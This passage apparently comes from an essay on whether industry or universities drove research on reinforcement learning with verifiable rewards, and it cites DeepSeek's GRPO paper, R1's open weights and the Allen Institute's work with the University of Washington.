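The two organisations most closely associated with RLVR don't fit well with the argument that industry led and universities followed. DeepSeek is a company, but the paper that introduced GRPO lists three interns from Tsinghua and Peking universities as its first authors. DeepSeek also gave away R1's weights, so commercial demand for the model cannot fully explain why outsiders valued it. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit,worked with the University of Washington to publish and name RLVR two months before R1, and it kept preference training afterwards.

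One reply is that academics can follow industry by working on whatever the most impressive recent models have made important, even if that work doesn't serve a company's customers. In 2025 those models came from OpenAI and DeepSeek. This version of the explanation fits both examples, but it is weaker because it no longer implies that money or commercial interests directed academic research. Scientists also follow striking results from other universities, as they had done with DPO.
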